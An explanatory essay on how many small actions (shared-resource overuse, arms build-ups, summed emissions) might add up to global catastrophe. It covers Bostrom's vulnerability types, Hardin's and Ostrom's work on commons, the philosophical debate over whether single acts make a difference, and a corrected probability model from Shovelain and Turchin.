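# Global catastrophe from many small actions: overused commons, arms races and summed errors

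## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

A global catastrophe is harm on a world scale, with the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough threshold. One way people could cause such a catastrophe is through a single malicious actor, meaning one person or small group that intends mass destruction and could bring it about alone. Another is the aggregate route, in which many actors (any people, firms, states or machines whose choices affect the outcome) each add a small part of the harm. No single contribution would be enough, and no contributor needs to want the result. The usual example of harm that builds up this way is the warming of the climate by billions of drivers, farmers and power companies, though whether it could reach the scale of a global catastrophe is a separate question.

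Two claims about the aggregate route are easily confused. The possibility claim is that many minor actions can combine into a global catastrophe. The comparative claim is that they are more likely to cause one than a single malicious actor is. To support the possibility claim, one has to describe a process in which small harms accumulate and show that it could run far enough to cause a global catastrophe. The comparative claim also requires estimates of two probabilities, over the same period and for the same severity of catastrophe, and both are hard to estimate. A reader could accept the possibility claim and still think that a small group with an engineered virus is the greater danger.

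### Bostrom's types of vulnerability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the clearest published version of the possibility claim in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what kinds of technology would devastate civilization by default in a world organised roughly like the present one. In that world, states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

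Bostrom's "Type-2b" vulnerability is the same as the aggregate route. It exists at a level of technology where "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action" and the combined effect is devastation. His example is a hypothetical climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the actual one, so that the world would face 15 or 20 degrees of warming, where the forecasts he cites give roughly 3 to 4.5 by 2100. He adds that fossil fuels might have been cheaper, clean energy harder to develop, and the damage slow to appear and then abrupt. In a footnote he describes a less remote variant, in which industry finds far more uses for chlorofluorocarbons (refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer and also trap heat very strongly) and the effect on the climate arrives late. Bostrom uses these cases to show how the world could be vulnerable, and does not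 offer present-day warming as an instance of Type-2b.

Bostrom also gives a rough estimate of how small the private gain could be. Suppose an action open to almost everyone saves each person who takes it a fraction X of annual income, and suppose civilization collapses if half the world's population takes it. He thinks half the population would give in when X is perhaps less than 1 per cent. If people became altruistic enough to hold out until X reached 2 per cent, they would avert the disaster only in the narrow range of cases where the gain lies between 1 and 2 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is his judgement of what is plausible, but the argument requires only that most people would take the action for a gain that is small compared with what is at stake.

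The single malicious actor belongs to Type-1, where a technology makes mass destruction too easy. Bostrom's example is a counterfactual history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A large population will include a few people who want to use it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, a group he calls the "apocalyptic residual". Type-1 is a little broader than the single malicious actor. Each bomb ruins one city, so devastating civilization might take hundreds of bombers who have never met. This resembles the aggregate route because no bomber does enough damage alone, but each one intends mass murder. A case in which one person releases a pathogen that kills billions would fit the single malicious actor exactly.

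Type-2a concerns powerful actors, chiefly states, that can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that whichever side struck first would survive largely unscathed. Fear of the other side's first strike would then give even a government that did not want war enough reason to launch. Such a strike falls outside the aggregate route because one actor's decision would do the damage, but the arms build-up before it fits. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a combined 70,000 warheads in 1986 through many separate decisions, no single one of which created the danger. Bostrom also puts under Type-2a a race to build machine superintelligence, in which a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless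 competitor.

He has one more category, Type-0, for plain bad luck, such as a physics experiment with a hidden flaw in its safety analysis. Unlike in Type-2a and Type-2b, the actors would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate perfectly.

The types also differ in how many people must contribute to the harm. Bostrom points out that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of those who could drive a car or fell a few trees did so. Type-2b therefore requires motives with wide appeal (money, status, convenience), while Type-1 requires a rare motive and a cheap weapon. A state would have to intercept nearly every attempt in advance to prevent a Type-1 catastrophe, which is why Bostrom discusses surveillance at such length. It could deal with something like his extreme global warming by fining polluters after the fact, even if a few escaped. The difficulty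 is getting enough states to adopt such fines.

### Why ordinary motives are enough

Elementary economics and game theory explain how reasonable people end up in a Type-2b situation. An externality is a cost that an act imposes on others, and that the actor therefore ignores. Suppose two firms, A and B, share a lake. Each can treat its waste, at a cost of 3, or dump it untreated. A firm that dumps does damage worth 2 to itself and another 2 to its neighbour. The table gives A's total cost and then B's, so smaller numbers are better.

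| | B treats | B dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **A treats** | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **A dumps** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |

If B treats, A pays 3 if it treats and 2 if it dumps. If B dumps, A pays 5 if it treats and 4 if it dumps. Either way A saves 1 by dumping, and B is in the same position. So both dump and pay 4 each, although each would have paid 3 if both had treated. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Both dumping is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice.

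With 100 firms on the lake and the same costs, each act of dumping still does damage worth 2 to every firm, and a firm still saves exactly 1 by dumping. Each firm pays 3 if all of them treat their waste and loses 200 if all of them dump. The gain from dumping has not changed, but the damage has grown with the number of firms, which is why a private gain of 1 per cent of income could be enough to ruin a civilization in Bostrom's example. Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" is the best-known version of the many-player case. Telling a firm that dumping is harmful would change nothing, because the firm already knows this and still does better by dumping.

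### Earlier and neighbouring ideas

Economists described the pattern on a much smaller scale long before anyone applied it to the end of civilization. Alfred Kahn's *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966) starts with the loss of a passenger railway at Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only transport that ran reliably in all weathers. Travellers took it when the weather was bad and otherwise went by car, bus or plane. The fares did not cover the cost, and in May 1959 the railway closed the line, which dismayed people who had mostly travelled by other means.

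Each traveller decided only about a single trip, which could not determine whether the service survived, while the railway had to make one all-or-nothing decision. Kahn proposed testing whether the closure was a mistake by asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the train available. If the pledges came to more than the fares people actually paid, the market had failed. Judging from his own case, Kahn thought they would have. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces his general statement that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a large decision X, it does not follow that those consumers would have voted for X if asked.

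In 1982 the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment. Between 1950 and 1970 the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their marshland. Nobody had planned this, and the public might well have opposed it, but landowners and developers converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and nobody ever had to decide about the marshland as a whole. Kahn's and Odum's examples establish that the mechanism is real. However, the loss of a railway line or a stretch of coastal marsh is far smaller than the loss of a tenth of humanity, and neither writer claimed that they were comparable.

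Writers on existential risk started instead by asking who might destroy the world. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, a much stricter standard than global catastrophe. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres complained that the field had studied dangerous technologies closely but had hardly looked at the people who might use them. Torres listed superintelligent machines, loners with a private grievance, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Most real terrorists are unlikely to want extinction, because a group that wants territory or political power needs a surviving population to rule, and anyone who wants everyone dead has to be willing to die too. The paper describes climate change and the loss of species as accidental by-products of industry, and treats them mainly as "context risks" that make conflict more likely.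 Torres's list has no category for a catastrophe caused by millions of contributors.

Alexey Turchin answered within the year with *The map of agents which may create x-risks* (2016), where "x-risk" means existential risk. He added superpowers, which in his view had created most of the global risks of the twentieth century, and corporations, because they were leading the work on general AI. He also added people who might build a doomsday weapon for blackmail. These additions shift attention from fanatics to institutions with ordinary aims. But Turchin expected the dangerous actors to become smaller and more numerous as technology spreads, until millions of people have biotechnology labs at home. At that point, he wrote, their number will matter more than their motives. This worry is about many actors who could each cause a catastrophe alone, so it is closer to Bostrom's Type-1 than to his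 Type-2b.

The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought a related idea into AI policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts had been sorting the dangers into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm. They added a third perspective, structure, which covers the incentives and surroundings that push even competent and well-meaning people towards risky choices. To test whether a risk is structural, they imagine one person or organisation behaving differently. The danger would drop considerably in a case of misuse or accident, but it would stay about the same in a structural case because somebody else would have done much the same thing. One of their examples is an interpretation of the First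 World War, still disputed among historians, in which interlocking railway timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilization even though the trains worked as intended.

The three categories overlap in practice. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the crash a technical accident. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that structural risks can overlap with accidents and misuse, and that a category defined by "important" structural causes would have vague boundaries.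 Structural risk also covers more than the aggregate route. If better sensors made one country's missiles easy to find, and its frightened leader fired first, the cause would be structural, but a single actor would have committed the destructive act.

### Does anyone say that it is more likely?

None of these authors argues the comparative claim in full. Bostrom does not rank his types by likelihood. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask analysts to consider structure alongside accidents and misuse, but do not say it is the larger danger. Turchin's remark about superpowers is a judgement about the last century, and a superpower is not a minor contributor.

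Torres comes nearest. *Agential Risks* observes that far more people seem able to cause an existential disaster by accident than are likely to cause one on purpose. Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, goes further and suggests that if dangerous technologies become widely accessible, error could be an even greater threat than terror. The article supports this with a calculation. Give 500 people access to a button that destroys everything, and let each have a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in a given decade. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them presses it is

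1 − (1 − 0.01)^500 ≈ 0.99.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a different kind of disaster. Any one of those 500 buttons is enough to cause the catastrophe, so the calculation gives the chance of a single fatal act. On the aggregate route no single act is fatal, and the question is whether *n* small harms of size *h* together exceed some ruinous total *T*, even though *h* is far below *T*. A world could be safe by one measure and not by the other. The comparison differs too, because Torres contrasts accident with malice, while the comparative claim contrasts many contributors with one.

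The claim also appears, less clearly, in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter takes the post's author to believe that negligent but unintended events could make up "maybe even the majority of the probability" of an existential catastrophe from AI. This is a reader's paraphrase and covers only AI. It would also fit negligence by one large company as well as the combined carelessness of thousands.

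Anyone defending the comparative claim also has to say how severe a catastrophe they mean. Bostrom chose his 15 per cent threshold partly because he thought an outcome well short of extinction could already justify drastic measures. Even so, as a share of the world's population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. Torres's button kills everyone. Many small harms might plausibly kill a tenth of humanity through failed harvests and the wars that follow, yet leave survivors in places the damage did not reach. Someone trying to kill everyone would look for those survivors. The comparative claim could therefore be true of global catastrophes but false of existential ones.

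## How can acts that seem harmless add up to a disaster?

Several quite different processes can turn many small contributions into one large harm, and they behave differently as the number of actors grows.

### Four ways for contributions to combine

The simplest is accumulation in a stock, meaning a quantity that carries over from one year to the next. If *n* actors each add an amount *a* every year, and a fraction *r* of the stock drains away, then

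stock next year = (1 − r) × stock this year + n × a.

If each of the 100 firms in the lake example dumps one tonne of waste a year, and the outflow removes 5 per cent of the waste in the water each year, a lake that starts clean will hold about 800 tonnes after ten years. The level keeps rising towards *na*/*r*, here 2,000 tonnes, which is twenty times what the firms add in a year. If nothing drained away, the level would rise for as long as the firms kept dumping. Even if they stopped, about half of the waste would still be there thirteen years later. Where damage is proportional to the level, each tonne does the same amount of damage.

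A threshold is a total beyond which harm sets in abruptly or cannot be undone. Call that total *C*. Then

harm = 0 if a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ C, and harm = L if the sum is greater than C,

where *L* is some large loss. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. The stock renews itself as long as everybody keeps to a fixed catch. One extra fish seems to make no difference, but if several dozen villagers each take one, the population crashes. Put *C* at 40 extra fish. In a year when 40 villagers cheat, nothing happens, and in a year when 41 cheat, the village loses its livelihood. Past experience is a poor guide here, because a long run of harmless years looks the same whether the village is far below the threshold or just under it.

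With interaction, the whole exceeds the sum of the parts. If each actor alone does harm *a*, and each pair of actors does a further harm *b* that neither would do without the other, then

total harm = n × a + b × n(n − 1)/2.

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, ten actors do 14.5 units of harm, of which the pairs account for 4.5. A hundred actors do 595, of which the pairs account for 495, although each actor's own contribution is unchanged. The pairs' share rises because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of actors. For example, a factory might discharge warm water into a river while a farm upstream lets fertiliser run off into it. Warm water holds less oxygen, and algae that grow on the fertiliser use up oxygen as they rot, so fish that could survive either discharge alone may die from the two together. An inspector who tested each discharge separately might well pass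 both.

The remaining process is repeated chances of a single sufficient act. If each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of causing the catastrophe in any one year, and the chances are independent, then over *T* years

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

Torres's 500 people with a button are an example of this. The harms never combine, so this is not aggregation in the strict sense. If the person whose act completed the disaster had acted alone, the button would still have destroyed everything, but the villager would only have taken one fish from a healthy lake. Repeated chances are a better model of the rival danger, in which a growing number of people can each cause a catastrophe alone.

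### Repeated chances with a growing number of actors

In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Justin Shovelain and Alexey Turchin (2018) try to work out how fast that danger would rise. They assume that any group with access to a dangerous technology, whatever its motives, has some small yearly chance of causing a catastrophe with it. That covers malice, accident and the case they consider most dangerous, in which somebody takes a calculated risk and underestimates it.

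The first calculation assumes a fixed number of groups. With 100 groups and a chance of 0.00001 per group per year, the combined risk is about one in a thousand each year. The accumulated probability reaches 10 per cent after about 105 years and 95 per cent after about 3,000 years.

Then they let the number of actors grow as equipment gets cheaper. In their illustration there is one actor at the start and e^(0.5*t*) actors after *t* years, which makes 403 in year 12. To get the accumulated probability they put this number into the fixed-number formula:

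P = 1 − (1 − p)^(t × n(t)).

This multiplies the elapsed time by the final number of actors, as though all 403 had been active for the full twelve years. Most of them had only just arrived. What should stand in the exponent is the accumulated number of actor-years, which is the sum of the actors present in each short interval, or

∫₀ᵗ e^(0.5s) ds = 2 × (e^(0.5t) − 1).

By year 12 that comes to about 805 actor-years, while the draft's shortcut gives about 4,841. The table shows both versions with *p* = 0.00001.

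| Year | Actors by then | Probability, draft's shortcut | Probability, actor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 403 | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 2,981 | 38% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 22,026 | 99% | 36% |
| 24 | 162,755 | nearly 100% | 96% |

With the correction, most levels of risk are reached four or five years later, but the curve is just as steep. The probability still climbs from 1 per cent to 95 per cent in about eleven years, close to the "dangerous decade" that Shovelain and Turchin predict. They are also right that the result hardly depends on the starting value of *p*. Dividing it by ten delays the curve by only about five years.

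The growth rate matters much more. The draft describes its illustration as doubling every two years, but e^(0.5*t*) doubles every 1.4 years. With a true two-year doubling, the probability of catastrophe at year 12 is about 0.2 per cent, and the rise from 1 to 95 per cent takes about sixteen years. In another version of the model, the technology also becomes more dangerous, and catastrophe is almost certain within three years. But that near-certainty is built into the formula, which raises each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from below 0.0002 to 1 over the same three years.

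All the curves assume that the number of capable actors keeps multiplying without limit and that the hundred-thousandth newcomer is as dangerous as the first actor. There is little evidence for either assumption. The formula also treats the actors' failures as independent, which would be wrong if their errors were correlated (shared a cause). Shovelain and Turchin stopped work on the draft in 2018, and it still contains their question about whether the substitution is legitimate. The draft is best read as a demonstration of how quickly exponential growth in *n* can outweigh a small *p*, not as a forecast.

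The draft does describe one way harms could add up. Several smaller epidemics, started by different people at about the same time, could together equal a global one. Shovelain and Turchin think that smaller disasters would normally come first and halt technological progress before anybody could cause the largest ones, but that many small disasters might happen at once if the number of people capable of causing them grew very fast. The harms would accumulate and probably also interact, since the sick would need the same hospitals. The draft offers no calculation for this case, and although it mentions interactions between risks, its model leaves them out. The people involved also differ from Bostrom's drivers and tree-fellers, because releasing a dangerous pathogen, even a minor one, is far worse than a slightly damaging act.

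### Is each act really harmless?

The firms on the lake know that dumping does harm, and they dump because most of the harm falls on others. A more troubling case is the actor who cares about everyone equally and asks what difference one act will make. If the true answer is "none", altruism gives that actor no reason to refrain, and a population of altruists could do itself as much damage as egoists would.

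In a 1975 thought experiment by Jonathan Glover, a hundred armed bandits come upon a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes and eats one villager's lunch, plainly harming that person. The following week the bandits return, and each takes one bean from every villager's bowl, which holds a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before.

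Glover answered that the harm can be divided among the acts, so if it takes a hundred acts to produce a noticeable loss, each act does a hundredth of it. This works for the beans, but dividing up a total can also credit people with effects they did not have. Kagan borrows a counterexample from Derek Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, although four of them could have saved all 25. An equal division credits the fifth person with five lives, which might seem to justify joining the group even when that person could have saved somebody else instead.

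Parfit took up the puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of the harmless torturers, which the New Statesman (2025) retells. In the ordinary version, a torturer turns a dial from 1 to 1,000 and puts one victim in agony. In the altered version, there are a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, and each torturer turns every victim's dial by one notch. The victims end up in the same agony, but none of them can feel the difference that one notch makes, so every torturer can say that no one would have suffered less without him.

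Kagan tries to show that this defence always fails. He starts with cases in which a few acts each trigger a large harm and the rest do nothing. His main example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have been sold. A customer who buys one chicken has only a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order, but that order causes 25 more chickens to be raised and slaughtered. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird individually. In general, if every *m* acts cause a further loss *L*, and an actor has no idea how close the total is to the next multiple of *m*, one more act causes an expected loss of *L*/*m*.

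Kagan points out that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on how many people buy chickens that day, so the 25th customer is not the only one to blame. If exactly 50 people buy, any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. If 67 people buy, none of them could have changed the number of orders, not even the 50th, because the next customer would have triggered the second order instead. The chance that the total is an exact multiple of 25 is still 1 in 25, so the expected effect of a purchase is the same.

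The torturers look like a harder case because no single switch appears to trigger anything, but Kagan argues that at least one must make a difference to the victim. In his argument, a machine has a thousand switches, and the victim is asked "Are you in pain?" at each setting. With no switch thrown, the answer is no. If no switch made a difference to how the victim felt, the answer would still be no after one switch, after two, and so on up to a thousand. But with all thousand thrown, the victim is in agony and says so. At least one switch must therefore have changed how the victim felt, even if the victim only went from reporting mild discomfort ten times in a hundred to eleven. Every torturer has some chance of having thrown such a switch.

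Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, disputed Kagan's argument in a 2011 reply. She argued that words such as "pain" may have no sharp boundary, and if so, there need not be a particular switch at which the harm begins or grows. She also denies that a small change in the cause of a harm must itself be a small harm. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she gives the example of a car trip that raises the sea by a trillionth of a metre, which might not change any of the consequences of the higher sea. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion is wrong.

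For these kinds of disaster, vagueness is probably the lesser problem. It may be unclear when a fish population stops being "healthy", but that is because the word is vague, and the fish will leave a definite number of offspring whatever anyone calls them. Pain is the difficult case because, unlike the harm of starvation, flooding or death, its harm consists in how it feels.

### What if the threshold is a long way off?

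In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Mark Budolfson (2018) accepts for the sake of argument that there is always a threshold somewhere, but disputes Kagan's reasoning about the expected effect of a single act. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour burns the leftovers in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. One extra customer could in principle cause him to print 5,000 more shirts, but anybody who knows his sales record knows that this is very unlikely. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore close to zero, whereas Kagan's reasoning would put it at about one shirt.

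Budolfson thinks it is a mistake to set the chance of making a difference at one divided by the number of acts needed. The chance depends much more on how far the present total is from the nearest tipping point, and people often know something about that. Real supply chains have slack at every stage. Supermarket meat that passes its date goes to dog food, and ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to, almost regardless of a one-cent change in price. Budolfson argues that these buffers need not be large as long as they are reliable. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky's survey of the subject uses these buffers to explain why expected value may not give an individual a reason to act.

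A purchase at Richard's shop can have an expected effect far below the "fair share" that Kagan's method assigns to it, or several times above it. Suppose his monthly sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance that one more customer takes sales from 18,000 to 18,001 is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of a purchase is 0.00000006 of a shirt. Now suppose average sales rise to 18,000 with the same spread. The chance becomes about 1 in 1,250, and the expected effect of a purchase rises to four shirts.

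So the same kind of act can have almost no expected harm when a system is far from its threshold, and much more than average when it is close. Budolfson's customers could tell which situation they were in because Richard's habits were so regular. The villagers on Kagan's lake may have no idea when the stock will crash, and if so, Kagan's calculation is much more reasonable. His calculation is least reliable when people have good evidence that the system is far from its threshold, which is also when a disaster is least likely.

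If an act has no expected effect, there may still be other reasons against it. Parfit proposed that an act which harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should count as a member of the harmful set. She also considers Christopher Kutz's theory that people share responsibility for whatever they do as part of a joint project. That could cover the torturers if they are working together, but it does not obviously cover people driving to work, who have no common project. Her own position, which she develops further in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, is that an act can play a significant part in bringing about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. This may explain why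 somebody ought to refrain, but it does not make the act more harmful, so it has little bearing on the size of the total harm.

### The harm done by one person's emissions

Researchers have tried to put a figure on the harm done by each person who emits greenhouse gases. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heruristics*, sets out the usual method. Divide the emissions from one activity, *d*, by all the emissions responsible for climate change, *e*, and multiply the result by the total harm, *h*:

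harm per activity = (d / e) × h.

John Nolt's *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011) applied this reasoning to a whole lifetime of emissions. He put the average American's share at about one two-billionth of present and near-future emissions. If those emissions cause suffering or death for four billion people over the next thousand years, one American seriously harms or kills two of them. Nolt called the estimate crude, and the four billion is an assumption about a thousand years in which people might adapt or might fare much worse. Gesang's more basic objection is that the formula gives an average, not an expected harm, because it divides up a total without accounting for the probability that this particular person's emissions will have any effect. Budolfson's T-shirt example shows that the two can be very different.

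R. Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) avoids that objection by estimating the effect of emitting one additional tonne. Bressler added deaths from changed temperatures to a standard model of the climate and the economy, and found that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one additional death by 2100. That is roughly what three and a half average Americans emit in their lifetimes, so each would cause about 0.29 of a death.

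Bressler's estimate depends heavily on three assumptions. First, his main scenario has the world warming by 4.1 degrees by 2100, which is more than in most recent projections under present policies. With steep cuts in emissions, the deaths per tonne fall by about half. Second, he counts only deaths that result directly from temperature, which leaves out those from floods, failed harvests and wars, and he counts none after 2100. Third, his model makes damage rise smoothly with temperature. This implies that every extra tonne does some harm, which Nefsky and Budolfson question, although the low end of his range is below zero.

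A drive that burns a little over four litres of petrol emits about 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which on Bressler's central estimate means one death for every 440,000 such drives. Budolfson argues, as Nefsky reports, that a single drive does not do even that much harm. If it pushed the atmosphere over some dangerous threshold, the atmosphere would have crossed the same threshold an imperceptible moment later anyway, because "an entire planet of other people" is emitting all the time.

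The philosopher John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a delay of a fraction of a second can change where a storm strikes and how severe it is. Nefsky points out that such a change is as likely to make the weather better as worse, so the two possibilities cancel in an estimate of expected harm. She finds a different reply stronger. Global emissions may one day peak and decline. If the peak happens to coincide with a threshold, a single drive could determine whether it is crossed, because no one else's emissions would have crossed it a moment later. She considers this coincidence highly unlikely.

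Any given drive is unlikely to be decisive, but a small chance of a very large loss can still matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity will emit between one and two trillion more tonnes of carbon dioxide before it stops, with every total in that range equally likely, and that crossing a threshold somewhere in the range would kill 100 million people. The chance that any given tonne is decisive is then one in a trillion. Multiplying that by 100 million deaths gives 0.0001 expected deaths per tonne, a little under half of Bressler's figure. Unlike surplus T-shirts, surplus carbon dioxide isn't cleared away at the end of each month. Much of it stays in the air for centuries, so one person's tonne still counts towards the total when the total stops growing.

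However, buffers can keep a person's choices from affecting the atmosphere. An airline will usually fly a scheduled route even with one more empty seat, so giving up a flight resembles not buying one of Richard's shirts more than giving up a drive does. Where a government sets a fixed cap on total emissions, one person's restraint may let someone else emit more.

Nefsky has a further objection that applies even if the expected harm is real. She compares Ms Lavish, who heats an indoor pool and takes her SUV out for fun on most Sundays, with Ms Green, who lives in a tiny flat and very occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Lavish's drives can emit the same amount as one of Green's and give the same pleasure. The expected harm is then either enough to make both drives wrong, which Nefsky finds implausibly strict, or too small to make Green's drive or any one of Lavish's wrong.

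That is a serious problem for an account of moral duty. When measuring damage, though, it seems right to count equal emissions equally, and Lavish differs from Green in emitting far more often. A charge on each tonne would reflect this without anyone having to judge whether a particular trip was wrong, since Green would pay it a few times a year and Lavish almost every day.

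## Why do people overuse what they share?

The atmosphere, like the lake that the firms pollute, is a commons, a shared resource that is hard to close off and that each use depletes. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin explained why people tend to ruin such resources, using the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it sells for, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing harms the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his own part is "only a fraction of −1". He therefore keeps adding animals, and the other herdsmen do the same until they have ruined the pasture.

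In 1832, the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted" and gave much the same answer as Hardin later did, according to Econlib. Hardin pointed out that pollution is the same problem in reverse, because people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. He thought private property could save a pasture, but nobody can fence the air, so for pollution he wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to discharge it. His main concern was population growth, and he concluded that the freedom to have children was intolerable. That conclusion is less convincing now, because birth rates in most rich countries have fallen below replacement level without coercion.

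### How overuse grows with the number of users

A standard model makes Hardin's reasoning more precise. Suppose *N* herders share a pasture, herder *i* keeps *x*ᵢ animals, and *X* is the total. Each animal brings in *a* − *bX*, because more animals mean less grass for each, and costs *c* to keep. Herder *i* then earns

xᵢ(a − bX) − c·xᵢ.

One more animal earns its owner *a* − *bX* − *c*, but it also takes *b* off the value of each animal the owner already has. The herder stops adding animals when the gain equals the loss:

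a − bX − c = b·xᵢ.

All the herders face the same condition, so they all keep the same number, *X*/*N*. Substituting this for *x*ᵢ gives the total at the Nash equilibrium:

X = N/(N + 1) × (a − c)/b.

The break-even point, (*a* − *c*)/*b*, is the number of animals at which each one's value equals its cost. A single owner of the whole pasture would count the loss that each added animal causes across all *X* animals, and would stop at half the break-even point. The herders' combined profit is *X*(*a* − *bX* − *c*), and the ratio of its value at the equilibrium to its value at the optimum is 4*N*/(*N* + 1)².

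With *a* = 110, *b* = 1 and *c* = 10, the break-even point is 100 animals.

| Herders | Animals each | Total animals | Total profit | Share of the best possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 100% |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2,222 | 89% |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 900 | 36% |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 4% |

Hardin wrote that each man must increase his herd "without limit", whereas the herders in the model stop just short of the break-even point, because nobody keeps an animal that loses money. Ninety-nine herders waste nearly all the profit, but the grass survives. Waste becomes ruin only if something is added to the model, such as a threshold. If the grass dies for good once more than 85 animals graze on it, five herders who don't know this will keep 83 animals and be safe. When a sixth arrives, the six will keep 86 and lose the pasture. Harm to outsiders could also turn waste into a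 disaster, because the herders' profits don't include it.

The exact fractions depend on the value of an animal falling in a straight line as the herd grows, but overuse would occur with any curve on which each animal lowers the value of the others. If the herders had very different costs, the least efficient would drop out and the rest would use the pasture as a smaller group would. The model also assumes that each herder chooses once, for private profit, without any agreement. Herders who meet every year can limit their herds for as long as their neighbours do, and they can make rules.

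### Commons that people have managed well

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career studying that last point. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom 2000) reports that many communities had saved their shared resources by themselves over long periods, while others had let their forests and fisheries decline. The conventional theory had predicted that users would always fail. One case in her earlier book *Governing the Commons* is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the alpine meadows than they could feed through the winter.

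Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, describes a laboratory version of the pasture. Eight players divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return depended on how much they all invested. The group would have earned most by investing 36 tokens in the resource, but the Nash equilibrium was 64. These are one half and eight-ninths of the break-even point of 72, the same fractions as in the herders' model. Players who could not communicate invested more than 64 tokens, so they did even worse than the model predicts.

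After ten rounds, some groups could talk face to face. Nothing enforced their promises, yet their joint returns rose substantially. Other groups could pay to fine one another but could not talk, and they spent so much on fines that their net returns fell. Groups that could talk and chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the maximum after paying the fines. In the model, eight selfish users earn about 40 per cent.

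Field studies support the same conclusion. In Nepal, farmers grew more rice, shared water more fairly and kept irrigation systems in better repair when they ran the systems themselves than when the government did. Farmer-run systems also performed better in a larger set of 229 systems. A comparison of 163 forests in several countries found no difference in density between legally protected forests and the rest. These comparisons can't show how much the rules themselves helped, because people who already trust each other may find it easier both to make rules and to leave trees standing.

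Ostrom had hoped to find particular rules that worked everywhere. Her team found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about how much they may take, but none that reliably separated success from failure. She therefore looked for more general features of long-lived commons, which she called design principles. In a later review of over 100 studies, two-thirds confirmed that most of the principles held in robust systems and were missing from failed ones. The table lists the principles and how each might fare in a global commons.

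| Principle | In a global commons |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | Everyone is a user, and nobody can shut out a newcomer |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Difficult, because those who gain most from use may suffer least from the damage |
| Users take part in making the rules | Governments can negotiate, but future generations cannot |
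| Users, or people accountable to them, monitor use and the resource | Feasible where satellites or inspectors can measure both |
| Penalties start low and rise with repeated violations | No authority above the states can impose them |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | International courts are slow and usually need the consent of both sides |
| The government recognises the users' right to make rules | States need nobody's permission |
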